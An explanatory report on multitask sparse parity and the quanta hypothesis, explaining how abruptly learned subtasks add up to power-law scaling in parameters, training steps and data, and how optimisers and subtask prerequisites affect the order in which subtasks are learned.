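# Multitask sparse parity: how abruptly learned subtasks add up to a smooth scaling law

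## The puzzle and the task built to study it

Multitask sparse parity is a synthetic learning task for neural networks. Each example is a string of 0s and 1s with a yes-or-no answer, which is determined by one of several hundred rules. A few rules are common and most are very rare. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the task in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to study a puzzle about language models. As these models grew, their average performance improved smoothly, while some abilities seemed to appear all at once.

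### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them step by step to improve the network's predictions on a set of examples. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, called simply the loss here. For one prediction, the loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 1/2 gives 1 bit and 1/4 gives 2 bits. A language model predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and its loss is the average over all its predictions on a large body of text.

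In 2020 this average turned out to follow a simple rule. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, as long as neither data nor training time held the model back, the loss L fell as a power of the number of parameters N:

L ∝ N^(−α_N), with α_N ≈ 0.076.

The amount of training data D gave a similar law with exponent 0.095. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose steepness is the exponent. These lines are shallow. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws, though "law" is a strong word for them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall,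 so only the excess above it follows the line. The text treats the whole relationship as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes.

Individual abilities, by contrast, sometimes improved abruptly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples is a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture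 or training objective was the reason, but a later model, Google's PaLM, scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or result from how the tests are scored, a debate covered in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

Ganguli and colleagues had a partial answer to the puzzle. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance changes slowly, just as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. But they added that it was unclear when or why the jumps happen. Their argument also doesn't explain why the average should follow a power law rather than some other smooth curve.

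The models in these examples are old, but the loss is still in daily use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a common measure of progress between developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used his published figures to calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed body of code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This trend is not a scaling law in N, because a fall over calendar time mixes the effects of larger models and better methods. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, on raw text.

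### Sparse parity and its hidden progress

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if the number is even. In sparse parity, only a few positions count, and the learner has to work out which ones from example strings and their labels. For example, if the string is 01101001 and the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 8, the bits that count are 1, 1 and 1. Three is odd, so the label is 1. Flipping any one of these three bits would change the label, but flipping any of the other five would not.

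Suppose the learner has found position 2, which is one of the three correct positions. Among strings with a 1 there, positions 5 and 8 hold 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, and the corresponding labels are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the labels are still evenly split. They remain evenly split if the learner also finds position 5, because the label then depends on the bit at position 8, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the parity of any set of positions other than the correct one has zero correlation with the label. A guess with two of the three positions right therefore scores no better than a guess with none. Until the learner has all three, its best prediction is a probability of 1/2 for each label, which gives a loss of 1 bit. After that, the loss can drop to zero.

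The difficulty is searching for the relevant bits, since very little data is enough to identify them. With 50 bits, 3 of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets, and each labelled example contradicts about half of the wrong ones. A learner that could check every set would nearly always find the right one from two dozen examples. Networks instead learn by gradient descent, which uses a batch of examples to compute how each weight should change to lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in that direction. In theory, when there is noise, the computation this method needs grows at least as fast as b raised to a power proportional to m, where b is the length of the string and m is the number of relevant bits.

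Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks come close to this limit. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, single neurons with a wave-like response, small transformers (the design behind language models) and an architecture that multiplies m weighted sums together. The strings had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. All of these designs could reach 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps by a lenient criterion, which required success in at least 5 of 25 random starts at the best of four step sizes. The transformers also needed batches of at least 16 examples. Learning time grew as a power of b, with an exponent that was roughly proportional to m and larger for longer strings.

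Each additional relevant bit makes a parity take much longer to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) recounts a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that fully connected networks of bounded size need at least on the order of b^(m−1) steps to learn a parity of m bits in a string of b bits. For strings of 100 bits, that is 10,000 steps for three relevant bits and a million for four, up to a constant factor, so a dataset with hundreds of parities has to keep m small.

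In almost all the training curves, the error stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then dropped rapidly. The exceptions came from wide networks with a polynomial response, whose error fell from the start. Barak and colleagues proved that, for an idealised version of the multiplying architecture, the error stays above 49% for nearly all of training when the string is long.

Experiments count against the idea that training is a blind search that eventually finds the solution by chance, even though a plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss looks like one. Blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples finished at similar times. Very wide networks, which should work like many searches in parallel, did not learn correspondingly faster.

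Barak and colleagues propose that the gradient slightly favors the relevant bits. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that a parity becomes a product. Early in training, the push on a bit's weight depends on the average product of the label, that bit, and a switch that shows whether the neuron is active. Suppose four bits are relevant. Multiplying the label by one of them cancels that bit and leaves a product of three, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of five. The switch depends a little on every bit, and if the neuron's starting weights are all equal in size, it correlates more strongly with products of three than with products of five. Relevant weights therefore receive a slightly stronger push. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. At any single step, the gap is much smaller than the random variation between small batches. Over t steps, however, the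 push adds up in proportion to t, and the random variation only in proportion to √t.

This accumulation is visible in two internal measures. The largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value rises steadily through the plateau, in a way clearly distinct from training on noise. The Fourier gap itself, in runs with a single wave-like neuron, was positive at the start and grew during training. The loss starts to fall only once the relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones, so it can fall abruptly without an abrupt change inside the network.

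It is less certain how far this carries over to other tasks. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites later proofs of hidden progress in settings such as teacher-student regression, where one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found much less of it on a similar-sounding task, deciding whether two whole numbers are both odd or both even. One internal measure began to change only about 50 passes through the data before the test loss, another changed at about the same time as the loss, and the movement of the weights levelled off early.

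### Hundreds of parities in one dataset

A single sparse parity task gives a loss curve with one plateau and one drop. Reproducing the puzzle takes a dataset that requires many abilities, some far more often than others. Michaud and colleagues conjectured that predicting text has this structure (the quanta hypothesis), and they built a dataset that has it too. Sparse parity suits the purpose because the experimenter knows exactly which bits matter and, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out, can measure progress on them directly instead of inferring it from the overall loss.

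For each subtask i, the experimenter first draws a random set S_i of m positions out of b, which then stays fixed. Nam and colleagues (2024) use the same dataset in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* and call the subtasks "skills".

Each input has two parts. The first contains one control bit per subtask, and exactly one of these bits is 1, which marks the active subtask. The second contains b task bits, each an independent coin flip. The label is the parity of the task bits at the positions in S_i, where i is the active subtask.

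A miniature version with four subtasks, eight task bits and three relevant bits shows how this works. Let the sets be S_1 = {1, 4, 6}, S_2 = {2, 5, 8}, S_3 = {3, 4, 7} and S_4 = {1, 2, 7}, and take the input

0100 01101001.

The second control bit is on, so S_2 applies. Task bits 2, 5 and 8 are all 1, so their sum is odd and the label is 1. If the control bits were 1000, the same task bits would have the label 0, because task bits 1, 4 and 6 are all 0. The label can't be predicted better than chance from the control bits alone, because half of all strings in each subtask have the label 1. A network has to find each set separately, and finding one doesn't help it find the others.

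What remains is how often each subtask comes up. Michaud and colleagues let the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most common subtask has probability

p_k = k^−(α+1) / Z,

where Z is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all subtasks and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number α sets how fast the frequencies fall off: the larger it is, the more the common subtasks dominate.

The main experiment used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and 3 relevant bits per subtask, with α = 0.4, so each input was 600 bits long. The sets of relevant bits overlap, and an average task bit is relevant to 15 subtasks and irrelevant to the other 485, so a network cannot just learn to ignore some of the bits. Each training batch had 20,000 examples. With these values, Z is about 2.90 and the subtask frequencies are as follows.

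| Rank of subtask | Share of samples | Expected examples per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5% | 6,900 |
| 2 | 13.1% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 275 |
| 100 | 0.055% | 11 |
| 500 | 0.0057% | 1.1 |

The ten most common subtasks make up nearly three quarters of the data. The most common one appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest, although the two are equally hard as parity problems. The rarest averages roughly one example per batch, and nearly a third of batches contain no examples of it.

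## How abrupt gains add up to a power law

When a network has learned some of the 500 parities and not the others, its average loss depends only on which ones it has learned. The quanta hypothesis extends this picture to many natural prediction problems. Michaud and colleagues called the separate pieces of knowledge or skill quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks.

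### The quanta hypothesis

The conjecture has three parts:

1. A prediction problem splits into a list of quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law, with p_k proportional to k^−(α+1), as in the toy dataset.

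If all this is true, a large network differs from a small one only in how far down the list it has learned, and its loss depends only on n, the number of quanta learned.

Two simplifications give a formula for that loss. Every sample is monogenic, which means that its prediction depends on at most one quantum. (In genetics, a monogenic trait such as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene.) Each quantum also lowers the loss on its own samples by the same amount, from L_0 to L_∞. The average loss is then

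L_n = L_∞ + (L_0 − L_∞) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of samples whose quantum is still missing. For an endless list it is close to the area under the frequency curve beyond n, which is n^−α / (αZ). Therefore

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α.

The exponent is α rather than α + 1 because the loss sums over all the quanta not yet learned, and this sum shrinks more slowly than its individual terms.

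On multitask sparse parity, L_0 is 1 bit and L_∞ is zero, so the loss in bits equals the share of samples that belong to unlearned subtasks. With α = 0.4 and 500 subtasks, about 0.27 bits remain once the 10 most common subtasks are learned, and about 0.065 once the 100 most common are. Learning the first subtask removes a third of a bit. Learning the hundredth removes about 0.0005 bits, far too little to see on a graph of the average loss, although the loss on that subtask falls from 1 bit to nearly zero.

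Assuming equal gains simplifies the calculation. Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case in which rare quanta bring larger gains, because a network without them can only guess from overall frequencies. The loss then contains an extra term proportional to n^−α log n but still approaches a power law when n is large.

The power law in the frequencies is harder to drop. If each quantum were half as common as the one before, the missing share would halve with every quantum learned, and the loss would fall exponentially in n. The theory therefore derives the power law in the loss from a power law in the frequencies. It doesn't explain why the frequencies should follow a power law, and the toy task can't test that part of the conjecture, because the experimenters chose the frequencies. The task can test whether networks learn the subtasks abruptly and in order of frequency, and how many they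 learn with a given amount of resources.

### What a quantum costs

To get from n to the usual scaling laws, Michaud and colleagues made one assumption about cost for each resource.

If every quantum takes up the same capacity, C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta. So n grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls with the same exponent α.

For training steps, they assumed that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k. The reasoning is that each step follows the average gradient over a batch, so a subtask half as common contributes half as much to the average and needs about twice as many steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* derives a similar rule from an approximation of gradient descent, but includes the quantum's difficulty as another factor. If the most common quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T × n^(α+1). After S steps, the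 network has therefore learned about (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta.

For data, the assumption is that a network learns a quantum if the training set contains at least τ examples of it. A set of D samples has about D × p_k examples of the k-th quantum. The last quantum learned is the one for which this number equals τ, so n is again proportional to D^(1/(α+1)).

| Resource | Assumed cost of the k-th quantum | Quanta learned | Exponent of the loss | Loss left after a tenfold increase, α = 0.4 |
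|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | The same for every quantum | ∝ N | α_N = α = 0.4 | 40% |
| Steps S | Proportional to 1/p_k | ∝ S^(1/(α+1)) | α_S = α/(α+1) ≈ 0.29 | 52% |
| Samples D | τ examples of it, so τ/p_k samples | ∝ D^(1/(α+1)) | α_D = α/(α+1) ≈ 0.29 | 52% |

Steps and data share an exponent because a rarer quantum takes more of both to learn. The exponent for parameters is different because a rare quantum takes up no more room in the network than a common one. The exponents change if later quanta are also harder. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, if the k-th quantum needs a number of parameters proportional to k^δ, then α_N falls to α/(1+δ). There is no obvious reason to expect such an increase in multitask sparse parity, since every subtask has three relevant bits.

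Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived the data exponent before the quanta hypothesis was proposed, using a learner that only memorises. Inputs come from an infinite list of items, each with a fixed label, and the kth item appears with probability p_k proportional to k^(−(α+1)). The learner stores each item with its label and makes an error only when it meets an item for the first time. After D samples, the probability of an error is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^D over all items. The learner has almost certainly seen any item much more common than 1/D and almost certainly hasn't seen any given item much rarer than that, so the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). One example is enough to learn an item, which amounts to a threshold of τ = 1.

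A learner can memorise a label from one example, but it needs more to learn a parity. With three relevant bits out of 100, even a learner that could check every possible set would need about 18 examples of a subtask. Michaud and colleagues point out that a high threshold makes the learning curve less noisy. If a subtask is expected to appear once in the training set, whether it appears at all is largely a matter of luck. If it is expected to appear 100 times, the actual number will usually be within 10 or 20 of that, so its rank almost determines whether it reaches the threshold. Hutter left out model size, and didn't know whether the relationship between α and the learning curve would hold beyond his toy model.

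### The 2023 experiment

Michaud and colleagues tested these predictions on the dataset with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, for a total of roughly 6,000 to 300,000 parameters. Each unit was a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. They trained the networks for 200,000 steps with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

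To measure scaling in parameters and steps, they drew fresh examples for every batch, so the networks never ran out of data. To measure scaling in data, they drew a fixed training set of between 10,000 and 5 million samples and trained a single, sufficiently wide network on it for many passes. Repetition can lead a network to start memorising the examples, so they used early stopping, recording the loss at the point in training where the average loss on unseen test examples was lowest. The smallest training set has only 5 or 6 examples of the hundredth subtask and usually none of the rarest, while the largest has almost 300 examples of the rarest.

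The average loss fell roughly as a power law in all three resources, but the loss on each subtask fell abruptly. During training, each subtask had the plateau and sudden drop typical of a single sparse parity, and the drop came earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones. Similarly, each subtask had a rough network size and training set size below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* reports that, on a similar dataset of 64 two-bit parities, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for the median subtask.

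Networks learned the subtasks only roughly in order of frequency, and the order was noisier when the researchers varied the number of parameters than when they varied the amount of data. They suspected that the noise came from the random starting weights, which may influence which subtasks a network learns. The comparison is slightly biased against the parameter results because all the data-scaling runs used the same random seed and network size, while networks of different widths can't share their starting weights.

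So a smooth average can consist almost entirely of abrupt changes, at least on data designed to show this. That part of the theory is well supported. The exponents are a stricter test, because many other mechanisms could also produce a curve that looks straight on logarithmic axes.

### Where the exponents miss

The clearest discrepancy is in the exponent for training steps, α_S. For α = 0.4, the theory predicts about 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. They traced the difference to the theory's assumption that a subtask's learning time is proportional to p_k^−1. When they counted a subtask as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits, they found that learning time was proportional to p_k^−0.81. With this exponent, the rarest subtask takes about 1,150 times as long to learn as the most common one, instead of the roughly 6,000 times the theory predicts.

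However, this can't explain even half of the gap, because putting 0.81 into the derivation gives α_S = 0.4/(1.4 × 0.81), or about 0.35.

To see whether the pattern was general, the researchers repeated the experiment for a range of values of α, in 467 runs that took about 1,450 hours of computing time. All the curves still looked like power laws, but none of the three relationships matched the theory exactly:

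- α_S was consistently above α/(α+1).
- α_N was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. Michaud and colleagues suggested that a larger network may not only have more capacity but also be easier to train.
- α_D was well above α/(α+1) when α was small.

They suspected that early stopping caused the discrepancy in the data exponent. The average test loss reached its minimum while the network was still learning some of the rarer subtasks, so the recorded loss didn't reflect the network learning them. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number learned was close to the predicted D^(1/(α+1)). This supports the threshold assumption and suggests the discrepancy comes from the step from subtasks to loss. Early stopping is only a partial explanation, though, because it raises the loss for every training set and makes the curve steeper only if it raises the loss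 proportionally more for small sets than for large ones.

There is another likely cause, which Michaud and colleagues do not discuss. The derivation assumes an endless list of quanta, but the dataset has only 500 subtasks. A network that has learned all of them has no loss left, so the tail ends at 500 and the loss is proportional to

n^−α − 500^−α.

On logarithmic axes this curve bends downwards. With α = 0.4, its local slope is about 0.5 at n = 10 and 0.84 at n = 100, instead of 0.4 throughout. Going from 10 subtasks to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of about 4, compared with 2.5 for an endless list. Hutter saw the same bend in a word-classification problem built from the first 20,469 words of a book. With enough samples, the error fell faster than the fitted power law, because the text contains a limited number of different words.

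This correction fits the results for steps quite well. At n = 10, the finite list and the measured learning times together give α_S ≈ 0.45, the observed value. At n = 100 the same calculation gives 0.74, so the match depends on which part of the curve one fits and is only weak evidence for the correction. The correction also matches the pattern in the results for data. The smaller α is, the more of the loss lies in the missing tail beyond 500. At n = 10, the cut-off steepens the slope by about 84% if α = 0.2 but only 2% if α = 1, and the measured α_D was furthest from the theory when α was small.

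The finite list makes the parameter discrepancy harder to explain. It can only steepen a curve, and it does so most at small α, where the measured α_N was too shallow. Something else must be flattening those curves by more than the finite list steepens them. The cause may be a detail of the set-up, since a later test on a related parity task in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* found parameter slopes within 6% of α for three values of α. Its data slopes were off by 10 to 27%.

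### Trading size for steps

The derivation treats each resource as a separate limit. Network size and training steps each cap the number of subtasks a network can learn, and the network learns as many as the lower cap allows, so adding more of the other resource doesn't help. On a contour plot of network size against training steps, each line of equal loss would consist of two straight pieces meeting at a right angle.

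Michaud made such a plot for multitask sparse parity in 2026, and it shows that larger networks reach a given loss in fewer steps. This trade-off between network size and training steps would not occur if the two limited learning independently. The 2023 paper had already listed the assumption of independence among its limitations, noting that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice.

Work on single parities offers a possible reason. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on fixed sets of examples, with 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. In the theory behind this result, each hidden neuron starts with different random weights, and a few happen to get weights that make the relevant bits easier to detect. A wider network is more likely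 to contain such neurons, and training strengthens them all in parallel.

Edelman and colleagues also proved a lower bound for gradient descent with noise. It concerns the product of the number of parameters, the number of steps, and roughly the number of samples behind each gradient. Unless this product exceeds about half the number of possible sets of relevant bits, times the desired probability of success, there is some parity that the network will fail to learn. In principle, more of one resource can therefore make up for a shortage of another. The bound doesn't guarantee that real networks will make this trade efficiently, and Barak and colleagues had found that very wide networks did not learn a parity correspondingly faster when they had unlimited fresh data.

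If width does speed up the search for each of the 500 subtasks, then T, the time needed for the most common one, falls as N grows. A larger network would have room for more subtasks and would also learn the rare ones sooner. This could help explain why α_N exceeds α when α is large, since the rare subtasks are then extremely rare and training is more likely to end before the network learns them. It would not explain the shallow slopes at small α.

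## What decides when each subtask is learned

The quanta theory predicts that the time to learn a subtask is proportional to 1/p_k, where p_k is the subtask's frequency, but the 2023 experiment found a weaker dependence on frequency. Later work derives the 1/p_k rule mathematically for plain gradient descent and shows that the rule changes with a different optimiser or when one subtask builds on another.

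### Frequency

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* replaces the network with a much simpler model, in which the two labels are +1 and −1. For each subtask k, the model has a fixed function g_k that gives the correct label if control bit k is on and 0 if it is off. The model multiplies each g_k by two trainable numbers, a_k and b_k, and adds up the results for all subtasks. The product R_k = a_k b_k measures how well the model has learned subtask k, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

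Training uses the squared difference between output and label as the loss, and plain gradient descent on random batches (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD). On average, each step makes these changes:

change in a_k = η p_k b_k (1 − R_k)

change in b_k = η p_k a_k (1 − R_k)

Here η sets the step size, and p_k appears because only examples of subtask k affect its two numbers. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. While both are tiny, neither moves much, but any growth in one speeds up the other, so their product takes off. As R_k approaches 1, the factor 1 − R_k brings the growth to a halt. If a_k and b_k start out equal and their product starts at r, then after S steps

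R_k = 1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) e^(−2η p_k S)).

This is an S-shaped curve with a plateau, a rise and a second plateau. It reaches 1/2 when (1/r − 1) e^(−2η p_k S) equals 1, which happens after

S = ln(1/r − 1) / (2η p_k)

steps. If r is the same for every subtask, only p_k differs between them, so the halfway time is proportional to 1/p_k.

A smaller starting value r makes the rise look more abrupt, because it lengthens the wait before the rise but not the rise itself. Measured in units of 1/(2η p_k) steps, going from R_k = 0.1 to 0.9 always takes about 4.4 units, while reaching the halfway point takes 4.6 units if r is 0.01 and 13.8 if r is one in a million. Even with r at one in a million, only the first few subtasks are learned strictly one at a time. With α = 0.6, the sixth subtask passes 0.1 before the fifth has reached 0.9, and further down the list many subtasks are rising at once. *Neural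 Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect of small starting weights in an approximation that also covers other kinds of layer, including the attention layers of transformers.

Despite the overlap, the loss still follows a power law. Every subtask follows the same curve, stretched in time by k^(α+1), and this is enough to make the loss fall as S^(−α/(α+1)). The curve needn't be S-shaped. Nam and colleagues also considered a version with one trainable number per subtask instead of two. Each subtask then improves fastest at the start, with no plateau, yet the exponents for steps, data and parameters are unchanged. A power law in the average loss is therefore not evidence that the subtasks are learned abruptly, which can only be checked by looking at them separately.

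The model also shows how best to divide a compute budget C = N × S between network size and training steps. The loss is roughly the sum of one term proportional to N^−α and another proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)). It is best to train just long enough for the network to learn the subtasks it has room for, which makes S proportional to N^(α+1) and the loss proportional to C^(−α/(α+2)). If α = 0.4 and the compute budget grows tenfold, the network should be 2.6 times as large and train for 3.8 times as many steps, which should reduce the loss to about 68% of its previous value.

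To test the timing, the researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on a small dataset with 5 subtasks, α = 0.6 and 32 task bits. Each subtask depended on 3 bits that no other subtask used. Because a network must first find these bits, the researchers multiplied every g_k by a constant B, which multiplies the speed of learning by B². Fitting the formula to a network trained on a single subtask gave B² = 1/22. With no further fitting, the formula predicted when the networks would start to learn each of the five subtasks, even though the most common is 13 times as common as the rarest. The networks took longer than predicted to finish learning, because several hidden neurons contribute to each parity and some of them develop late. A small transformer trained with α = 0.9 also started to learn its five subtasks at times proportional to 1/p_k.

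Since the functions g_k are ready-made, the basic model can learn a subtask from one example and store it in two parameters. To imitate a network, the researchers split each g_k into pieces. With D_c pieces and d_k examples of subtask k, training ends at

R_k = 1 − √(1 − d_k/D_c)

if d_k is below D_c, and at 1 otherwise. A value of about 800 fitted both the single subtask and the set of five. In effect this is the quanta theory's threshold τ, and it is far above the 13 or so examples that would be enough to identify the right bits in principle. The formula also gives too much credit for small numbers of examples, as real networks switched more abruptly. The researchers suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare subtask as noise in the common ones.

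When network size was the limit, the fit was 4 hidden neurons per subtask. Networks learned the common subtasks first, but this order was less reliable. Among ten networks with 10 hidden neurons, one learned the fourth subtask instead of the third, and another barely learned the second. The order was also noisier in the 2023 experiment when network size was the limit.

The model's main limitation is that it is given the parities from the start, whereas a network has to find the relevant bits, which is the hard part. The model replaces this search with constants fitted afterward. One constant works for all five subtasks because they are equally hard, but the model cannot predict its value for other parities, such as those of four bits. The test also differed from the 2023 experiment, which used cross-entropy and Adam. Nam and colleagues used squared error and SGD, but switched to Adam for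 the runs that varied network size, to help small networks escape nearly flat regions of the loss.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a related result for networks that do have to learn which directions in the input matter. Their inputs are vectors of normally distributed random numbers rather than bits. The target is a sum of many functions, each depending on the input along a single direction. The directions are perpendicular, and the k-th has a strength proportional to k^−β, with β above 1/2. A two-layer network trains on this target by SGD with squared error, seeing one fresh example per step. It makes almost no progress on the k-th direction until a time roughly proportional to k^β, then learns it within a comparatively short window. Together these sudden gains give a power law, which continues until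 the network runs out of neurons.

Nam and colleagues built independence between subtasks into their model, whereas Ren and colleagues proved that the directions hardly interfere with one another. The proof requires very small starting weights and many more input dimensions than directions, and it doesn't cover parities. Every example contains all the directions, which differ in strength rather than frequency. Learning the k-th direction lowers the loss in proportion to k^−2β, but takes only k^β times as long as learning the first. If these gains follow the same power law as the subtask frequencies, so that 2β = α + 1, the exponent for training steps is 2α/(α+1), twice that of the quanta theory. The exponent therefore depends both on how useful each quantum is and on how learning time varies with usefulness.

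### The optimiser

SGD takes small steps where gradients are small, but Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients can still move the weights quickly. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two independent sparse parities, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. The network also began to improve quickly on the rarer one only after it had finished learning the common one, which Liu and colleagues call the domino effect.

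The cause is easiest to see in SignGD, an extreme form of Adam that moves every weight by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only for the direction. At first, the common task's larger gradient determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned that task, its gradient vanishes and the rare task's gradient determines the directions instead. Since the steps have a fixed size, the network then learns the rare task as quickly as it learned the common one. In a simplified simulation with two tasks, the rare task's learning time grew roughly as 1/p under SGD. Under SignGD, it levelled off at twice the common task's learning time, and Adam's result fell between the two.

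Liu and colleagues turned this into a "domino model", in which a network learns tasks strictly in order of frequency and spends the same time on each. The number of subtasks learned is then proportional to S, and the loss falls as S^−α. Their paper writes the frequencies as k^−α, so their α is this report's α + 1. The table compares both theories with the 2023 measurements, for 500 subtasks and α = 0.4.

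| | Quanta theory | Domino model | Measured with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time and frequency | p_k^−1 | p_k^−0.71 | p_k^−0.81 |
| Time for the rarest subtask, relative to the most common | about 6,000 | 500 | about 1,150 |
| Exponent for steps, α_S | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The measured learning times lie between the two theories' predictions, as expected if Adam behaves partly like SGD and partly like SignGD. The measured α_S is higher than either theory predicts, but this doesn't rule out such a mixture, because the finite list of subtasks steepens the loss curve.

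Liu and colleagues then returned to multitask sparse parity, using a dataset the same size as in 2023, and tried four settings of Adam. For the settings that performed best, both α_S and α_N tended to lie between α/(α+1) and α, so neither theory matched precisely. One setting, which averaged the size of past gradients over a much shorter period than usual, gave a consistently lower α_N. The derivation of α_N depends only on how many subtasks fit into a network, so the choice of optimiser shouldn't affect α_N.

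The domino model assumes that each task is far more common than the next. That is roughly true for the most common subtasks, where the first is 2.6 times as common as the second. But the 100th is only 1.4% more common than the 101st, so neither can dominate the gradient. In the simulations, a clear sequence appeared only for the first few tasks, and only when frequencies fell steeply.

### Prerequisites

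Learning one subtask in multitask sparse parity doesn't help with learning another, whereas many real skills build on simpler ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, therefore introduced compositional multitask sparse parity, in which several control bits can be on at once. The label is the parity of the relevant bits of all the active subtasks. Their main experiment had 64 task bits and four simple subtasks, each with its own 4 relevant bits. In a composite subtask, all four control bits were on, so the label was the parity of 16 bits.

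The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and were trained with Adam. When the data contained the simple subtasks and the composite one in equal shares, 27 of 40 runs learned the composite subtask within 2 × 10^9 samples, and the successful runs typically needed at most 2 × 10^8. When the data contained only the composite subtask, none of the 40 runs learned it within 2 × 10^9 samples, even though they saw five times as many composite examples.

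Frequency can't explain this, since the runs that failed had more of the relevant data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four simple parities and the second combines the results, which only requires computing a parity of four values. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. As expected under this explanation, networks with a single hidden layer did worse, learning the composite subtask in 19 of 40 runs and much more slowly. This was still far better than training on the composite subtask alone, so some of the benefit must have another source. The researchers describe the task as fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong.

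*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* combines frequency and prerequisites in one rule. Each training step moves the weights towards a missing quantum by an amount that depends on the share p of examples that need it and on how directly their gradients point towards it. Dividing the remaining distance by this amount gives a learning time proportional to κ/p, where κ is the difficulty of the quantum given what the network has already learned. For example, computing x^8 from scratch may be hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. The quantum with the highest priority, p/κ, should be learned next.

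Under the rule, equally hard subtasks should be learned in order of frequency, most frequent first. In the study's run with 64 independent two-bit parities, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect match. Four further runs, with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies, gave correlations between −0.63 and −0.77. Frequency clearly matters, but it leaves much of the order unexplained, even among parities of the same size.

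The study introduced hierarchical sparse parity, in which subtasks build on each other. The subtasks form trees, and each has its own two-bit parity. The label of a root subtask is its parity. The label of every other subtask is the NAND of its parity and its parent's label, where NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network receives only the bits, the identity of the subtask and the label, so it has to learn any use of the parent from these.

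A change in frequencies alone could reverse the order of learning. With trees of two levels and three runs per setting, there were 96 pairs of a parent and a child to compare:

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

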